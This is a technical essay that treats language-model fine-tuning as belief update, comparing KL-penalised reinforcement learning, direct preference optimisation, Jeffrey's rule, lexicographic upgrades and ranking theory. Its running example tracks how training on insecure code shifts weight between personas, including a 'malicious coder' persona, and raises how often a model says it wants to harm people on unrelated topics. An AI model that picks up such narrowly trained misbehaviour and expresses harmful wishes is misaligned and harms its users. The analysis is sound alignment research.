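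*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula has the shape of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) takes the place of the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. Under the rearranged objective, the goal of training is to bring π as close as possible to π*. Statisticians call this variational inference. When a posterior is too hard to compute, they look for the nearest distribution within a family they can handle.

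They wrote that the reason for the penalty was not widely understood in 2022. They argued that without it, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. It would write the same poem every time it was asked for one. This would happen even if the search were perfect and the reward captured human taste exactly, because variety adds nothing to the reward.

The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Suppose a chatbot must never curse but should otherwise behave as before. The target is π0(y) b(y) / Z, where b(y) is 0 if the response contains a curse and 1 otherwise. (The paper swaps the 0 and the 1 by mistake.) A developer could approximate this target by fine-tuning, or reach it without training by discarding responses that contain curses and sampling again. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*,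 Korbak (2024) showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a special case of matching a model to a chosen distribution.

### Training on comparisons directly

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) turned the same optimum into a training method in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers had usually fitted a separate reward model to raters' comparisons and then run reinforcement learning against it. But the formula can be rearranged to show that any model π is optimal for the reward β log[π(y) / π0(y)] + β log Z.

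The method also needs an assumption about how raters choose. A common one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁))). This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This makes the method practical, because calculating Z would require summing over every possible response. A developer can then adjust π directly until it predicts the raters' choices as well as possible.

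For example, suppose β is 0.5, the reference model gives two responses a probability of 10% each, and the trained model gives them 20% and 5%. The implied difference in reward is 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69, which implies that raters will prefer the first response two times out of three. If they actually prefer it nine times out of ten, training will push the probabilities further apart. The method thus turns comparisons that record no strength of preference into quantities, by inferring strength from how consistently raters choose.

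The likelihood in direct preference optimisation is the probability of the raters' choices given the rewards, not the probability that some persona would have written the response.

### How far the Bayesian reading goes

We have to stipulate how a reward becomes a likelihood. If someone approves each response y with probability exp((r(y) − R)/β), where R is the highest reward available, then conditioning on approval gives π* exactly. But the developer chooses β, and halving it squares every approval probability, so the same ratings count as twice as much evidence. Supervised fine-tuning needs no such stipulation, because the probability that a persona would write the example is already a likelihood.

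The optimum also reweights responses, so it changes each persona's behavior as well as its weight. Applying the reward for insecure code to the three-persona mixture changes the weights of H, C and M to 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19. Because the reward favors insecure code from any persona, each persona also writes it more often. The careful helper now inserts a vulnerability 7% of the time instead of 1%, the careless coder 65% instead of 20%, and the malicious coder 97% instead of 80%.

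Conditioning on one insecure sample produced insecure code at almost the same rate (43%, compared with 44% here), but it gave M a weight of 0.41. If the weights carry over to unrelated topics, the conditioned model says it wants to harm people in 21% of its answers on those topics, compared with 9% for the model trained on the reward.

The formula applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't address whether changes in behavior carry over from one prompt to another. If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, π* is identical to π0 on that prompt. A perfectly optimal model rewarded only for insecure code would write more of it and give the same dinner recipes as before. If reinforcement learning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave elsewhere, the cause must lie in how the network shares parameters between prompts.

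Real training doesn't reach the optimum π*, because the network may be unable to represent it and training ends after a limited number of steps. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view doesn't explain why the average reward in such training grows roughly with the square root of the divergence from the starting model. *ARMOR* (2026) compared two directions of the divergence after 100 steps. The penalty uses D(π ‖ π0), which mostly reflects responses the trained model still gives. The reverse, D(π0 ‖ π), is large when the trained model has nearly stopped giving responses that were common before. Raising β sharply reduced the first but was much less effective at reducing the second, so a penalised model can still lose much of the starting model's range of responses.

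Finally, a response with zero prior probability still has zero probability after conditioning. Language models almost never assign exactly zero, but a very small probability has much the same effect. To raise a response from one in a trillion to roughly even odds, its reward would have to exceed that of the alternatives by about 28 times β, and the model would almost never sample the response during training.

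### Recipes without the penalty

Many recent training recipes weaken the KL penalty or leave it out. Most of them build on GRPO, a method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one according to how far it beats the group's average. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), on the model of the same name, reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can give better results. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models, describes removing the penalty as common practice and reports that this allowed freer updates without destabilising training or leading the model to over-optimise the reward.

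The reasons vary. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains models to answer quickly or stop reasoning early, which the starting model rarely does, so a penalty for moving away from that model would work against the goal. For *Aryabhata 2* (2026), the developers had two H100 chips, which didn't have enough memory for both the reference model and the model in training.

These results weaken part of Korbak and colleagues' case. They had argued that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while methods that match a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning. They concluded that the usual recipe succeeds because of the matching. Olmo 3 didn't degenerate without the penalty, but its training still limited how strongly each update could change the model, and it stopped long before the theoretical optimum.

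Without the penalty, training has no posterior to approach. If every correct proof earns 1 point, a model that always writes the same correct proof scores as well as one that writes fifty different ones. The pretrained model still affects the result, but only because training starts from it and stops after a finite time.

The penalty can still be useful. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing it made GRPO collapse on tasks where the reward came only at the end, and errors increased as training went on. Those experiments trained models from scratch, so there was no pretrained reference, and the penalty measured divergence from a recent snapshot of the model instead. Some recipes for language models also update the reference during training. If each round reached its optimum, it would multiply the probability of every response by exp(r(y)/β), so after n rounds the total factor would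 be exp(n r(y)/β). Ten rounds at β = 0.5 would therefore produce the same distribution as one round at β = 0.05.

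## When is training closer to Jeffrey's rule than to Bayes' rule?

Under Bayes' rule, each sample multiplies the persona weights again, so a long run of similar samples pushes them towards certainty. A developer may instead want a model to do something at a particular rate, and want training to have no further effect once the model reaches that rate. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed an update rule with this property. It takes the new probability of a proposition as given and changes everything else as little as possible.

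### Setting a probability outright

Van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi (2008), in *Dynamic Update with Probabilities*, illustrate Jeffrey's rule with an object in a dark room. The object is equally likely to be any of five colours, of which red, yellow and green are light and brown and black are dark. Someone glimpses it and concludes that it is dark with probability 3/4. The rule sets "dark" to 3/4 and "light" to 1/4, then divides each amount among its colours in their old proportions. Brown and black rise from 0.20 to 0.375 each, and the three light colours fall to about 0.083 each.

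In general, the rule needs a partition, which is a set of propositions (called cells) of which exactly one is true. If possibility s belongs to cell φ, then

P_new(s) = P_old(s | φ) · P_new(φ)

Rigidity is the condition that P_new(s | φ) = P_old(s | φ) for every s and every cell. In the dark room, this means the glimpse doesn't change how probable brown is relative to black.

One could also treat the glimpse as ordinary evidence that is three times as probable if the object is dark. Combining it with the prior of 2/5 would give "dark" a probability of 2/3. Van Benthem and colleagues aren't sure that Jeffrey's rule is right to discard the prior here. But they also compare the rule to a command, "See to it that A", whereas updating on evidence means reasoning back to what made the evidence probable. A developer who chooses a target rate is giving a command, so there is less reason to let the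 old rate influence the result.

Jeffrey's rule makes the smallest change that produces the new cell probabilities, as *From Shallow to Deep Interactions Between Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Machine Learning* (2019) notes, if we measure change by Kullback–Leibler divergence. To see why, write p_i and q_i for the old and new probabilities of cell i. The divergence splits into two sums:

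D(P_new ‖ P_old) = Σ_i q_i log(q_i / p_i) + Σ_i q_i D(P_new(· | i) ‖ P_old(· | i))

The first sum depends only on the cell probabilities, which are given. The second sum measures change inside the cells and is zero exactly when rigidity holds. In the dark room, the first sum is 0.25. Giving the whole 3/4 to black would raise the second sum from zero to 0.52.

The KL-penalised optimum for a yes-or-no reward is a case of Jeffrey's rule. It multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by one factor and that of every unrewarded response by another, so the ratios within each group stay the same. In the insecure-code example, a β of 0.5 gave a 44% rate of rewarded responses, and a β of about 0.23 would give 90%. Jeffrey's rule takes this rate as an input, whereas in training the developer chooses β and the rate follows from it.

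### Why the partition matters

Suppose a developer applies Jeffrey's rule to the three personas and sets the probability of φ, "writes insecure code unasked", to 0.9. The careless coder C and the malicious coder M satisfy φ, but the careful helper H doesn't. The new weights are 0.10 for H, 0.75 for C and 0.15 for M. C remains five times as probable as M because both are in the same cell. On unrelated questions, the model would say it wants to harm people 7.5% of the time. It would write insecure code only 27% of the time, because C usually writes secure code.

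Suppose the 0.9 is the share of insecure code in a training set. The cells are "insecure sample" and "secure sample", and rigidity means that the probability that each persona wrote a given kind of sample stays fixed. For an insecure sample, the probabilities of H, C and M are 0.07, 0.52 and 0.41, as before. For a secure sample, they are 0.77, 0.22 and 0.01. Averaging the two sets, with nine times as much weight on the first, gives about 0.14 for H, 0.49 for C and 0.37 for M. Harmful wishes now appear in 19% of unrelated answers.

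The second partition is closer to supervised fine-tuning, because a dataset contains responses and no labels for the personas behind them.

### Matching frequencies and accumulating evidence

The second calculation is also one step of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting a mixture to data. The method estimates the probability that each component produced each example, then averages these probabilities over the dataset to get new weights. Jacobs (2023), in *A principled approach to Expectation Maximisation and Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, shows that this half of the method is Jeffrey's rule. The other half adjusts the components to fit the data better. In his example, 1,000 data points came from three sources with weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Four rounds of the method gave weights of about 0.54, 0.31 and 0.16, along with good estimates of how each source behaved.

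*Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2025) gives a short proof that an update by Jeffrey's rule never increases the divergence between the frequencies in the data and the model's predictions. The proof works because any fall in this divergence equals the rise in the average log-probability of the data. Supervised fine-tuning maximises the same average, so it has the same objective but takes smaller steps.

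Suppose a mixture has fixed components, and a softmax turns the personas' scores into weights. Then the gradient for each persona's score is the weight Jeffrey's rule would give that persona minus its current weight. In the example, these differences are −0.56 for H, +0.24 for C and +0.32 for M. A small training step changes the scores in those proportions, and training stops when Jeffrey's rule would leave the weights unchanged.

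Bayes' rule, as applied to personas so far, treats the whole dataset as evidence about a single author. Jacobs and Stein (2023), in *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming*, use a medical test to show how much this assumption matters. A disease affects 5% of people. The test is positive for 90% of those who have it and negative for 95% of those who don't. Three tests give two positives and a negative. Repeated use of Bayes' rule, which they call Pearl's rule after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, gives a 64% chance of disease, while Jeffrey's rule gives 33%. With 2,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, the first figure rises to almost 100% and the second stays at 33%. Jacobs and Stein suggest that the first calculation is about an individual and the second about a population.

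Specialists disagree about which calculation to use. Jacobs (2024), in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, sent a similar problem with a less reliable test to about a hundred colleagues in AI and medical statistics. In that problem, the two rules moved the 5% prior in opposite directions, to 4.3% under Pearl's rule and 7.3% under Jeffrey's. Seventeen colleagues replied, and none of them updated by Jeffrey's rule.

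Supervised training behaves like Jeffrey's rule when a model trains on its own unfiltered output. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) points out that under Jeffrey's rule, updating on what you already believe changes nothing. Similarly, the gradients from a model's own output cancel out, apart from sampling noise. For example, the three-persona model writes insecure code 9.7% of the time, so under Jeffrey's rule a dataset with that share of insecure code leaves its persona weights unchanged. Under Bayes' rule, a thousand such samples would shift almost all the persona weight to the careless coder, because 9.7% is too high for H and much too low for M. The rate of insecure code would then rise to 20%.

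The table extends the comparison to other datasets, assuming that the components stay fixed and each dataset is very large. The "matching" columns show where repeated Jeffrey steps end up.

| Insecure share of the data | Insecure code, Bayes | Harmful wishes, Bayes | Insecure code, matching | Harmful wishes, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 20% | 0% | 9.7% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 30% | 8% | 50% | 28% |
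| 90% | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |

When half the data is insecure, Bayes' rule eliminates H and leaves C five times as probable as M, because C and M explain the data equally well. Matching puts much more weight on M to bring the rate of insecure code up to 50%. In the last row, both methods put all the weight on M and still fall short of 90%, because M writes insecure code only 80% of the time. A real network could close the gap by changing the components.

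Matching may also explain why training shifts personas more slowly than Bayes' rule would predict. If every example is insecure, one Jeffrey step over the whole dataset changes the weights exactly as much as Bayes' rule does for one example, whether the dataset has ten examples or six thousand.

The contrast isn't absolute, though. Bayes' rule would also end up near 50% if the hypotheses were about mixtures, for example that the Assistant writes as M half the time. The persona selection model permits such hypotheses. What supervised training doesn't resemble is Bayesian inference about which one persona wrote everything. Jacobs (2021), in *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong*, puts the general difference in terms of what each rule improves. Pearl's rule makes the evidence more probable, while Jeffrey's reduces the divergence between prediction and data. (He also notes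 that the order of Jeffrey updates can affect the result.)

### Imposing frequencies on a language model

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, came close to implementing Jeffrey's rule in a language model. The developer lists features of a text and the frequency each should have. For example, every text should be about sports and half should mention a female character. The target is the distribution that has these frequencies and diverges least from the original model. With π0 for the original model, it has (or closely approaches) the form

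p(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(Σ_i λ_i φ_i(y))

Here φ_i(y) is 1 if text y has feature i and 0 if it doesn't, and the numbers λ_i are chosen to give each feature its required frequency. If there is only one feature, this is Jeffrey's rule, because every text with the feature gets the same factor.

One test of the method used a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that wrote biographies. Only 7.4% of these were about women, and the target was 50%. Jeffrey's rule would multiply the probability of every biography of a woman by 6.8 and that of every other biography by 0.54. The method calculates this target distribution by estimating λ from a sample of the original model's texts, which is easier than the next step, training a network to approximate the distribution. About 36% of the trained network's biographies were about women. In a test with four professions at once, biographies of scientists rose from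 1.5% to about 20%, half the target of 40%, while those of sportspeople fell from 19.5% to 11.9%, near their target of 10%.

Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, worked on the same problem with Gemma-2-9B-IT. When the model wrote a children's story about a lawyer, the lawyer was a woman only 18% of the time. They trained it towards equal numbers of men and women in each of a set of professions. Their better method, which directly penalises the gap between actual and target frequencies, left less than a third of the imbalance that the 2020 method did, but moved the model further from the original.

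*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets target frequencies for attributes such as race and sentiment in texts about different occupations, and checks the results over 100 runs. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trains models to draw numbers from a distribution that the prompt specifies. One version trains on the correct probabilities for each next token. The other trains on single draws, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and needs roughly ten times as many updates because each draw contains little information about a frequency.

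### From beliefs to preferences

Jeffrey's rule is about beliefs, but developers often fine-tune a model to change its goals. The philosopher Richard Bradley extended the rule to preferences using Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns every proposition a desirability as well as a probability. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by how probable each way is if the proposition is true.

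Bradley's rule sets new desirabilities for the cells of a partition. Its version of rigidity keeps the conditional desirability of X given cell A, which is the desirability of X and A together minus the desirability of A. If V stands for desirability and A_i for the cells, the result is

V_new(X) = Σ_i P_new(A_i | X) · [V_new(A_i) + V_old(X | A_i)]

In effect, everything in a cell gains or loses the same number of points.

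Suppose a coding agent believes that half of all code is secure, that 80% of secure code is slow to write, and that 80% of insecure code is quick to write. Suppose training then adds 4 points to secure code and subtracts 4 from insecure code.

| Outcome | Desirability before | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|
| Secure and quick | 10 | 14 |
| Secure and slow | 6 | 10 |
| Insecure and quick | 7 | 3 |
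| Insecure and slow | 3 | −1 |

With security held fixed, quick work is 4 points better than slow work both before and after training. But the overall desirability of quick work falls from 7.6 to 5.2, while that of slow work rises from 5.4 to 7.8. The agent's beliefs are the same and nobody trained it to be slow, but it now prefers slow work because slow work is more likely to be secure.

A developer who saw only the new preference might conclude that training had added a second goal. The developer can test this by offering the agent quick and slow versions of equally secure code. If the agent still prefers the quick version by the same margin as before, the single change in how it values security is enough to explain its behaviour.

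The rule resembles van Benthem and Liu's utility update, with one bonus for each cell, but it also has the probability-weighted average that their preference logics lacked. Applying it to a language model would require estimating desirabilities from the model's choices, which may not be consistent enough to fit any one set of numbers.

### Does training leave the ratios alone?

Rigidity is a reasonable assumption about a glimpse in a dark room but less plausible for a network, where the same parameters affect many responses. A change that makes insecure code more common will probably also affect which insecure programs the model writes.

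How far the ratios shift should depend partly on the training signal. A yes-or-no reward is the same for all responses in a cell, and a KL penalty penalizes changes to their ratios, so the optimum is rigid on each prompt. Supervised examples do not have this effect. If every insecure program in the dataset is a short Python function, training will favour short Python functions over other insecure programs. Jeffrey's rule could still describe this if every possible response had its own cell, but rigidity would then be trivial, because a cell with one member contains no ratios to preserve.

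Developers can test rigidity directly, since they can calculate the probability of any response before and after training. If the update is rigid, log[π(y) / π0(y)] is the same for every response in a cell. In the biography example, it would be about 1.9 for every woman and −0.6 for everyone else. If it ranged from −3 to 6 among the women, with scientists gaining most, training would have raised the number of women partly by changing which women the network wrote about. A simpler test is to compare the share of scientists among the biographies of women before and after training.

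The developer can also use the formula for divergence to measure the overall change inside the cells, by estimating the total divergence from the original model and subtracting the part that the new cell probabilities require. Smith and colleagues made a similar comparison in a simulation where they could calculate the exact solution for making one kind of output half as common. When that kind initially made up less than a tenth of the outputs, their better method moved the model further from the original than the exact solution did. Because there was only one yes-or-no feature, the extra divergence most likely came from changes inside the cells.

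Their other experiments suggest the same problem. One image model drew lions in about 36% of its wildlife pictures and foxes or wolves in fewer than 7%. After training towards equal shares, the shares were much closer to equal, but about 8% of the pictures showed animals from outside the wildlife class and some blended several animals together. Pure reweighting would have produced more of the foxes the model already drew. With the language model, they also checked six professions left out of training. The imbalance between men and women shrank in four and grew in two. A rule that makes the smallest change needed on each prompt would leave untrained prompts unchanged, so even the four improvements depart from it. A shared persona who casts men by default could explain the improvements, but not the two professions that got worse.

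Rigidity is hardest to test when the cells are personas, because responses aren't labelled with the persona that produced them. Naming a persona in the prompt, as Costa and Vicente did, is a rough substitute, and the changes they found are some evidence against rigidity. A stronger test would identify the active persona from the network's internal representations, then compare that persona's responses before and after training. This would work only if those representations were still recognisable after training.

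## Is a lexicographic upgrade the extreme case of reweighting?

A lexicographic upgrade keeps the order inside each group, much as a rigid update keeps the probability ratios inside each cell. This suggests that reweighting becomes an upgrade in the limit, as it favours one group more and more strongly. That holds for a yes-or-no reward, although ordinary probabilities can't fully describe the limit.

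### Lowering the price of change

Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 to the careless coder C and the malicious coder M, who satisfy φ ("writes insecure code unasked"), and 0 to the careful helper H. This reward goes to the personas themselves, so only their weights change, whereas rewarding responses in the earlier example also changed how each persona wrote. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the weights of C and M by exp(1/β) and then normalises all three weights, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

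| β | H | C | M | Order by weight | Chance of a harmful wish on an unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | H, C, M | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.09 | H, C, M | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.13 | C, H, M | 6.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.16 | C, M, H | 8.2% |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 | C, M, H | 8.3% |

C stays five times as probable as M in every row, because both are multiplied by the same factor. The last two rows have the order that the upgrade ⇑φ produces. The order in the row for β = 0.5 happens to match that of the milder policy, which promotes only the best φ-world.

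The order matches the upgrade well before β reaches zero. H starts out 14 times as probable as M, so M overtakes H once exp(1/β) exceeds 14, which means a β below about 0.38. Any finite list of personas with positive weights has such a threshold, but no single β works for every list. The upgrade puts M above H whatever M's starting weight, while reweighting would have needed a β below about 0.07 if M had started with a weight of one in a million.

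Before normalising, the optimum adds a fixed bonus of 1/β to the logarithm of each rewarded persona's weight, whereas a lexicographic upgrade corresponds to an infinite bonus. Utility update had the same limitation because its bonus is also fixed.

However, β has to approach zero without reaching it. With no penalty, a model that always wrote as M would score as well as one that wrote as C five times out of six. Even a tiny penalty breaks the tie in favour of the old ratio.

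### Why zero is the wrong number

The limit also erases differences between personas whose probabilities go to zero, while the upgrade keeps their order. Suppose H's weight of 0.70 were split between two personas, a patient helper with 0.60 and a curt helper with 0.10. For every positive β, the patient helper is six times as probable as the curt one. In the limit both have probability zero, but the upgrade still ranks the patient helper higher.

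One remedy is to use infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If we use Jeffrey's rule to set the probability of ¬φ to an infinitesimal ε, the patient helper gets 6ε/7 and the curt helper ε/7, while C and M share the remaining 1 − ε in their old ratio. This reproduces the upgraded order exactly, whatever positive weights the personas started with.

Van Benthem and colleagues describe lexicographic reordering as the natural counterpart of Jeffrey's rule in belief revision. The two match exactly only at the extreme. If the developer used Jeffrey's rule to give φ a weight of 0.8, H would have 0.20 and M 0.13, so H would still rank above M. To get the upgraded order in this example, the developer has to give φ a weight above 6/7.

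*Probabilistic dynamic belief revision* (Baltag and Smets, 2008) reaches the extreme without infinitesimals by using Popper functions. These take conditional probability as basic instead of calculating it as a ratio, so it can have a value even when the condition has probability zero. For finite sets, Popper functions are equivalent to the lexicographic probability spaces of game theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic update in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. Such a space is a list of ordinary distributions, and a later one matters only when the earlier ones give the condition probability zero. After the upgrade, the first distribution would give C 5/6 and M 1/6. The second would give the patient helper 6/7 and the curt helper 1/7, and would apply only if we learned that φ was false.

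In one of Baltag and Smets's updates, an agent hears an announcement φ and believes with probability x that it is true. This multiplies the odds of any φ-world against any ¬φ-world by x/(1 − x). A reward of 1 therefore has the same effect as an announcement with x = 1/(1 + exp(−1/β)), which is about 0.73 when β is 1 and 0.993 when β is 0.2. When x is exactly 1, every φ-world ranks above every ¬φ-world and the old order stays the same within each group, as in the lexicographic upgrade.

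Raising the probability given to new information from nearly 1 to 1 can make a large difference. In their example, Alice is certain that Charles took a million dollars from a box, and Bob lies to her that the money is still there. If she gives his claim a probability of 0.99, her belief doesn't change, because no finite factor can raise a probability of zero. If she gives it a probability of 1, she comes to believe the money is there. Similarly, a reward at any positive β leaves a persona of zero weight at zero, while an upgrade can move it from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

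In the extreme case, it also makes no difference whether an update takes the prior probability of φ into account. An announcement with x = 0.9 leaves H with a weight of 0.21, because the update takes H's large prior into account. Jeffrey's rule with φ at 0.9 leaves H with 0.10. As x and the probability that Jeffrey's rule assigns to φ approach 1, H's weight approaches 0 under both rules.

Baltag and Smets warn against reading "more plausible" as "more probable", though. In their ordering, one world is strictly more plausible than another only if it would have probability 1 once we learned that one of the two was actual. A world with probability 0.99 therefore ties with one at 0.01. So H, C and M all tie before training, and the upgrade leaves C and M tied above H. The table instead ranks personas by weight, which retains more information but applies the same operation differently.

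### Ranks as orders of magnitude

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed a theory that also records distances between possibilities. In *A Survey of Ranking Theory* (2009), he explains that a ranking function gives each possibility a grade of disbelief. At least one possibility must have grade 0, which means no disbelief. A proposition has the same rank as the least disbelieved possibility in it.

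We can think of rank n as a probability of about εⁿ, where ε is infinitesimal. Multiplying probabilities then means adding ranks, and adding probabilities means taking the smaller rank, because ε² + ε⁵ is hardly more than ε².

The personas need new starting numbers for this, since 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 are all ordinary probabilities and would all have rank 0. Suppose instead that H has rank 0, C has rank 1 and M has rank 3, so that each persona is negligible beside the one before. The rank of φ is 1, the lower of C's and M's. Subtracting it gives their ranks conditional on φ, which are 0 for C and 2 for M. Spohn's update, which he modelled on Jeffrey's rule, keeps the conditional ranks and gives ¬φ a chosen rank x, called the firmness:

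| Firmness x | C | M | H | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | C, H, M |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | C, then H and M tie |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | C, M, H |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 10 | C, M, H |

Any firmness above 2 gives the order of the lexicographic upgrade, but the ranks still distinguish a firmness of 3 from one of 10.

In a 1988 paper, Spohn first considered working with orderings alone. His initial proposal was the lexicographic upgrade, which he then rejected, partly because it isn't reversible. The order C, M, H could have come from H, C, M or from C, H, M, and one can't tell which from the order itself. A second upgrade, with ¬φ, gives H, C, M in either case. With ranks, one can restore the original state by returning ¬φ to rank 0 and φ to rank 1, which gives H, C and M their old ranks of 0, 1 and 3.

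He concluded that an update must specify how firmly to accept a proposition, and that the distances between possibilities matter as well as their order. His later survey gives the example of learning that there are tigers in the Amazon jungle. Someone who travels there and sees the tigers should accept this more firmly than someone who reads it in a sensationalist newspaper.

The coefficient β plays a similar role in training, because lowering it makes the same reward count for more. The closest match is a variant of Spohn's update that improves φ by a fixed number of ranks relative to ¬φ, whatever their starting ranks. *Belief Revision II Ranking Theory* (2013) likens an update of this form to Field conditionalization, a rule for updating probabilities.

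Rott (2007), in *Bounded Revision*, specifies firmness with a second sentence rather than a number. That sentence determines how far down the list of φ-worlds the promotion extends. His family of updates runs from the milder policy to the lexicographic one. Lowering β also leads to the lexicographic extreme, but it promotes every φ-world from the start, by an amount that grows as β falls.

Spohn hesitates to treat ranks as infinitesimal probabilities because the translation fails in small ways and would make belief almost the same as certainty. Few people would bet their lives on most of what they believe. The objection about certainty matters less here, because persona weights are already probabilities and needn't represent anyone's beliefs.

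### What the limit leaves out

At the extreme, repeating the training has no further effect, so the order is the same after one round or fifty. At β = 1, by contrast, one round lowers H's weight from 0.70 to 0.46, and a second round that uses the result as its reference model lowers it to 0.24.

The limit also excludes intermediate rates of behaviour. With β at about 0.67, the mixture writes insecure code 20% of the time. In the limit the rate is 30%, and the developer has no setting left to adjust.

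The preference order also doesn't show how hard the training is to reverse. Suppose the developer later wants the careful helper back and rewards only H. After training at β = 0.2, H still writes about one response in 65, so reinforcement learning has responses to reward. After training at β = 0.05, H writes about one in 208 million, and reinforcement learning would almost never sample one. Yet both models have the order C, M, H, and a single upgrade with ¬φ would return H to the top of either.

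### Why the reward has to be yes-or-no

The argument so far depends on C and M getting the same reward, but likelihoods generally differ between personas. Under Bayes' rule, M's weight approaches 1 as insecure samples accumulate, and the order becomes M, C, H. An upgrade with φ could never produce this order from the original one.

Two upgrades in sequence could produce the order M, C, H. The developer would first upgrade with "inserts vulnerabilities at least 20% of the time", which gives C, M, H, and then with "at least 80% of the time", which moves M to the top. In the limit, reweighting by a graded reward ranks possibilities by reward and uses the old order only to break ties. A series of upgrades, one for each level of reward from lowest to highest, gives the same ranking.

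At this extreme, a tiny difference in reward has the same effect as a huge one, so the limit can be a misleading guide to training at an ordinary β. Suppose the rewards were 0 for H, 0.79 for C and 0.80 for M. M would end up with all the weight in the limit, but it overtakes C only when β falls below about 0.006, while both overtake H once β is below about 0.30. Between those values, a single upgrade with φ gives the right order even though the reward is graded. Whether an upgrade is a good approximation therefore depends on the size of the reward differences relative to β and on how unequal the initial weights were.

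Formally, the ordinal model is an idealisation of one kind of reweighting, in which a whole group gains by the same overwhelming factor. Whether real training comes near that extreme is an empirical question, and so is whether a fixed list of personas is adequate, since both models only rearrange the possibilities they start with.

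## Which update rules give the same result in either order?

Developers usually fine-tune a model in several stages, so they have to choose their order. Two updates commute if they give the same result in either order. Reweighting by fixed factors commutes at any strength, but lexicographic upgrades usually don't, even though they are the limit of such reweighting. Jeffrey's rule usually doesn't commute either, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a fault.

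### Factors that multiply

Bayesian conditioning gives the same result in either order because it multiplies each weight by a likelihood, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. Suppose the three-persona model trains on one insecure program and one secure one. The careful helper's weight becomes proportional to 0.70 × 0.01 × 0.99, the careless coder's to 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.80 and the malicious coder's to 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.20. After normalising, the weights are about 0.13, 0.73 and 0.15 in either order. The intermediate weights do depend on the order. After the first program, the helper's weight is 0.07 if that program was insecure and 0.77 if it was secure.

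*Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) explains that order doesn't matter in the special case where neither result revises the other or makes it obsolete. Training can break that condition in at least two ways. If the second batch of data consists of the model's own responses, the first stage affects its contents, so swapping the stages also changes the evidence. If the first stage alters the personas themselves, the second batch no longer has its original likelihoods.

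Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also commutes, provided that each stage reaches its exact optimum and takes the previous stage's model as its reference. After stages with rewards r₁ and r₂ and penalty strengths β₁ and β₂, the model is

π₂(y) = π0(y) exp(r₁(y)/β₁ + r₂(y)/β₂) / Z

The rewards add, so their order doesn't matter. But if the second stage keeps the original model as its reference, r₁ drops out of the formula and the first stage has no effect on the optimum.

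For example, suppose one stage gives a point to the careless and malicious coders and another gives a point to the careful helper, both with β at 0.5. If the reference moves with the training, every persona ends up with the same total bonus, so the helper returns to its original weight of 0.70 in either order. If the reference stays fixed, the helper ends at 0.95 when the stage that rewards it comes last and at 0.24 when that stage comes first. A real run would probably keep some trace of the first stage, because it starts from that stage's model and stops early, but nothing in the second objective rewards keeping that trace.

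### Commands, suggestions and points

For rankings, let φ now mean "warns about risks" and ψ "goes into detail". Responses fall into four groups: both, only a warning, only detail, and neither. Suppose all four groups start out ranked equally. The table shows the results of applying the ranking rules to two instructions, one for φ and one for ψ.

| Rule | φ, then ψ (best first) | ψ, then φ (best first) |
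|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic upgrade | Both, detail only, warning only, neither | Both, warning only, detail only, neither |
| Milder policy (only the best move up) | Both, warning only, then the other two tie | Both, detail only, then the other two tie |
| Suggestion (links deleted) | Both on top, neither at the bottom, middle two incomparable | The same |
| Utility update (one point each) | Both on top, neither at the bottom, middle two tie | The same |

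The later instruction determines the order of the middle groups under lexicographic upgrades, but the earlier one does under the milder policy. Once the responses with a warning (φ) are on top, the best detailed responses (ψ) are the ones that also contain a warning, so the milder policy moves only those up for ψ.

Suggestions to promote plain facts give the same result in either order because each deletes a fixed set of links. This also means that conflicts stay unresolved. Van Benthem and Liu observe that suggesting p and then not-p removes the links in both directions, which leaves the two kinds of world incomparable. Utility update, which adds fixed bonuses, leaves them tied instead.

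The order of two lexicographic upgrades matters in practice only when no available response satisfies both instructions. If a user asks for a five-word answer, it may not have room for both detail and a warning, so the top-ranked response will be the kind the developer promoted last. The upgrades commute exactly when one proposition implies the other, because one of the middle groups is then empty. For example, the two upgrades that moved the malicious coder to the top commute, because inserting vulnerabilities at least 80% of the time implies inserting them at least 20% of the time.

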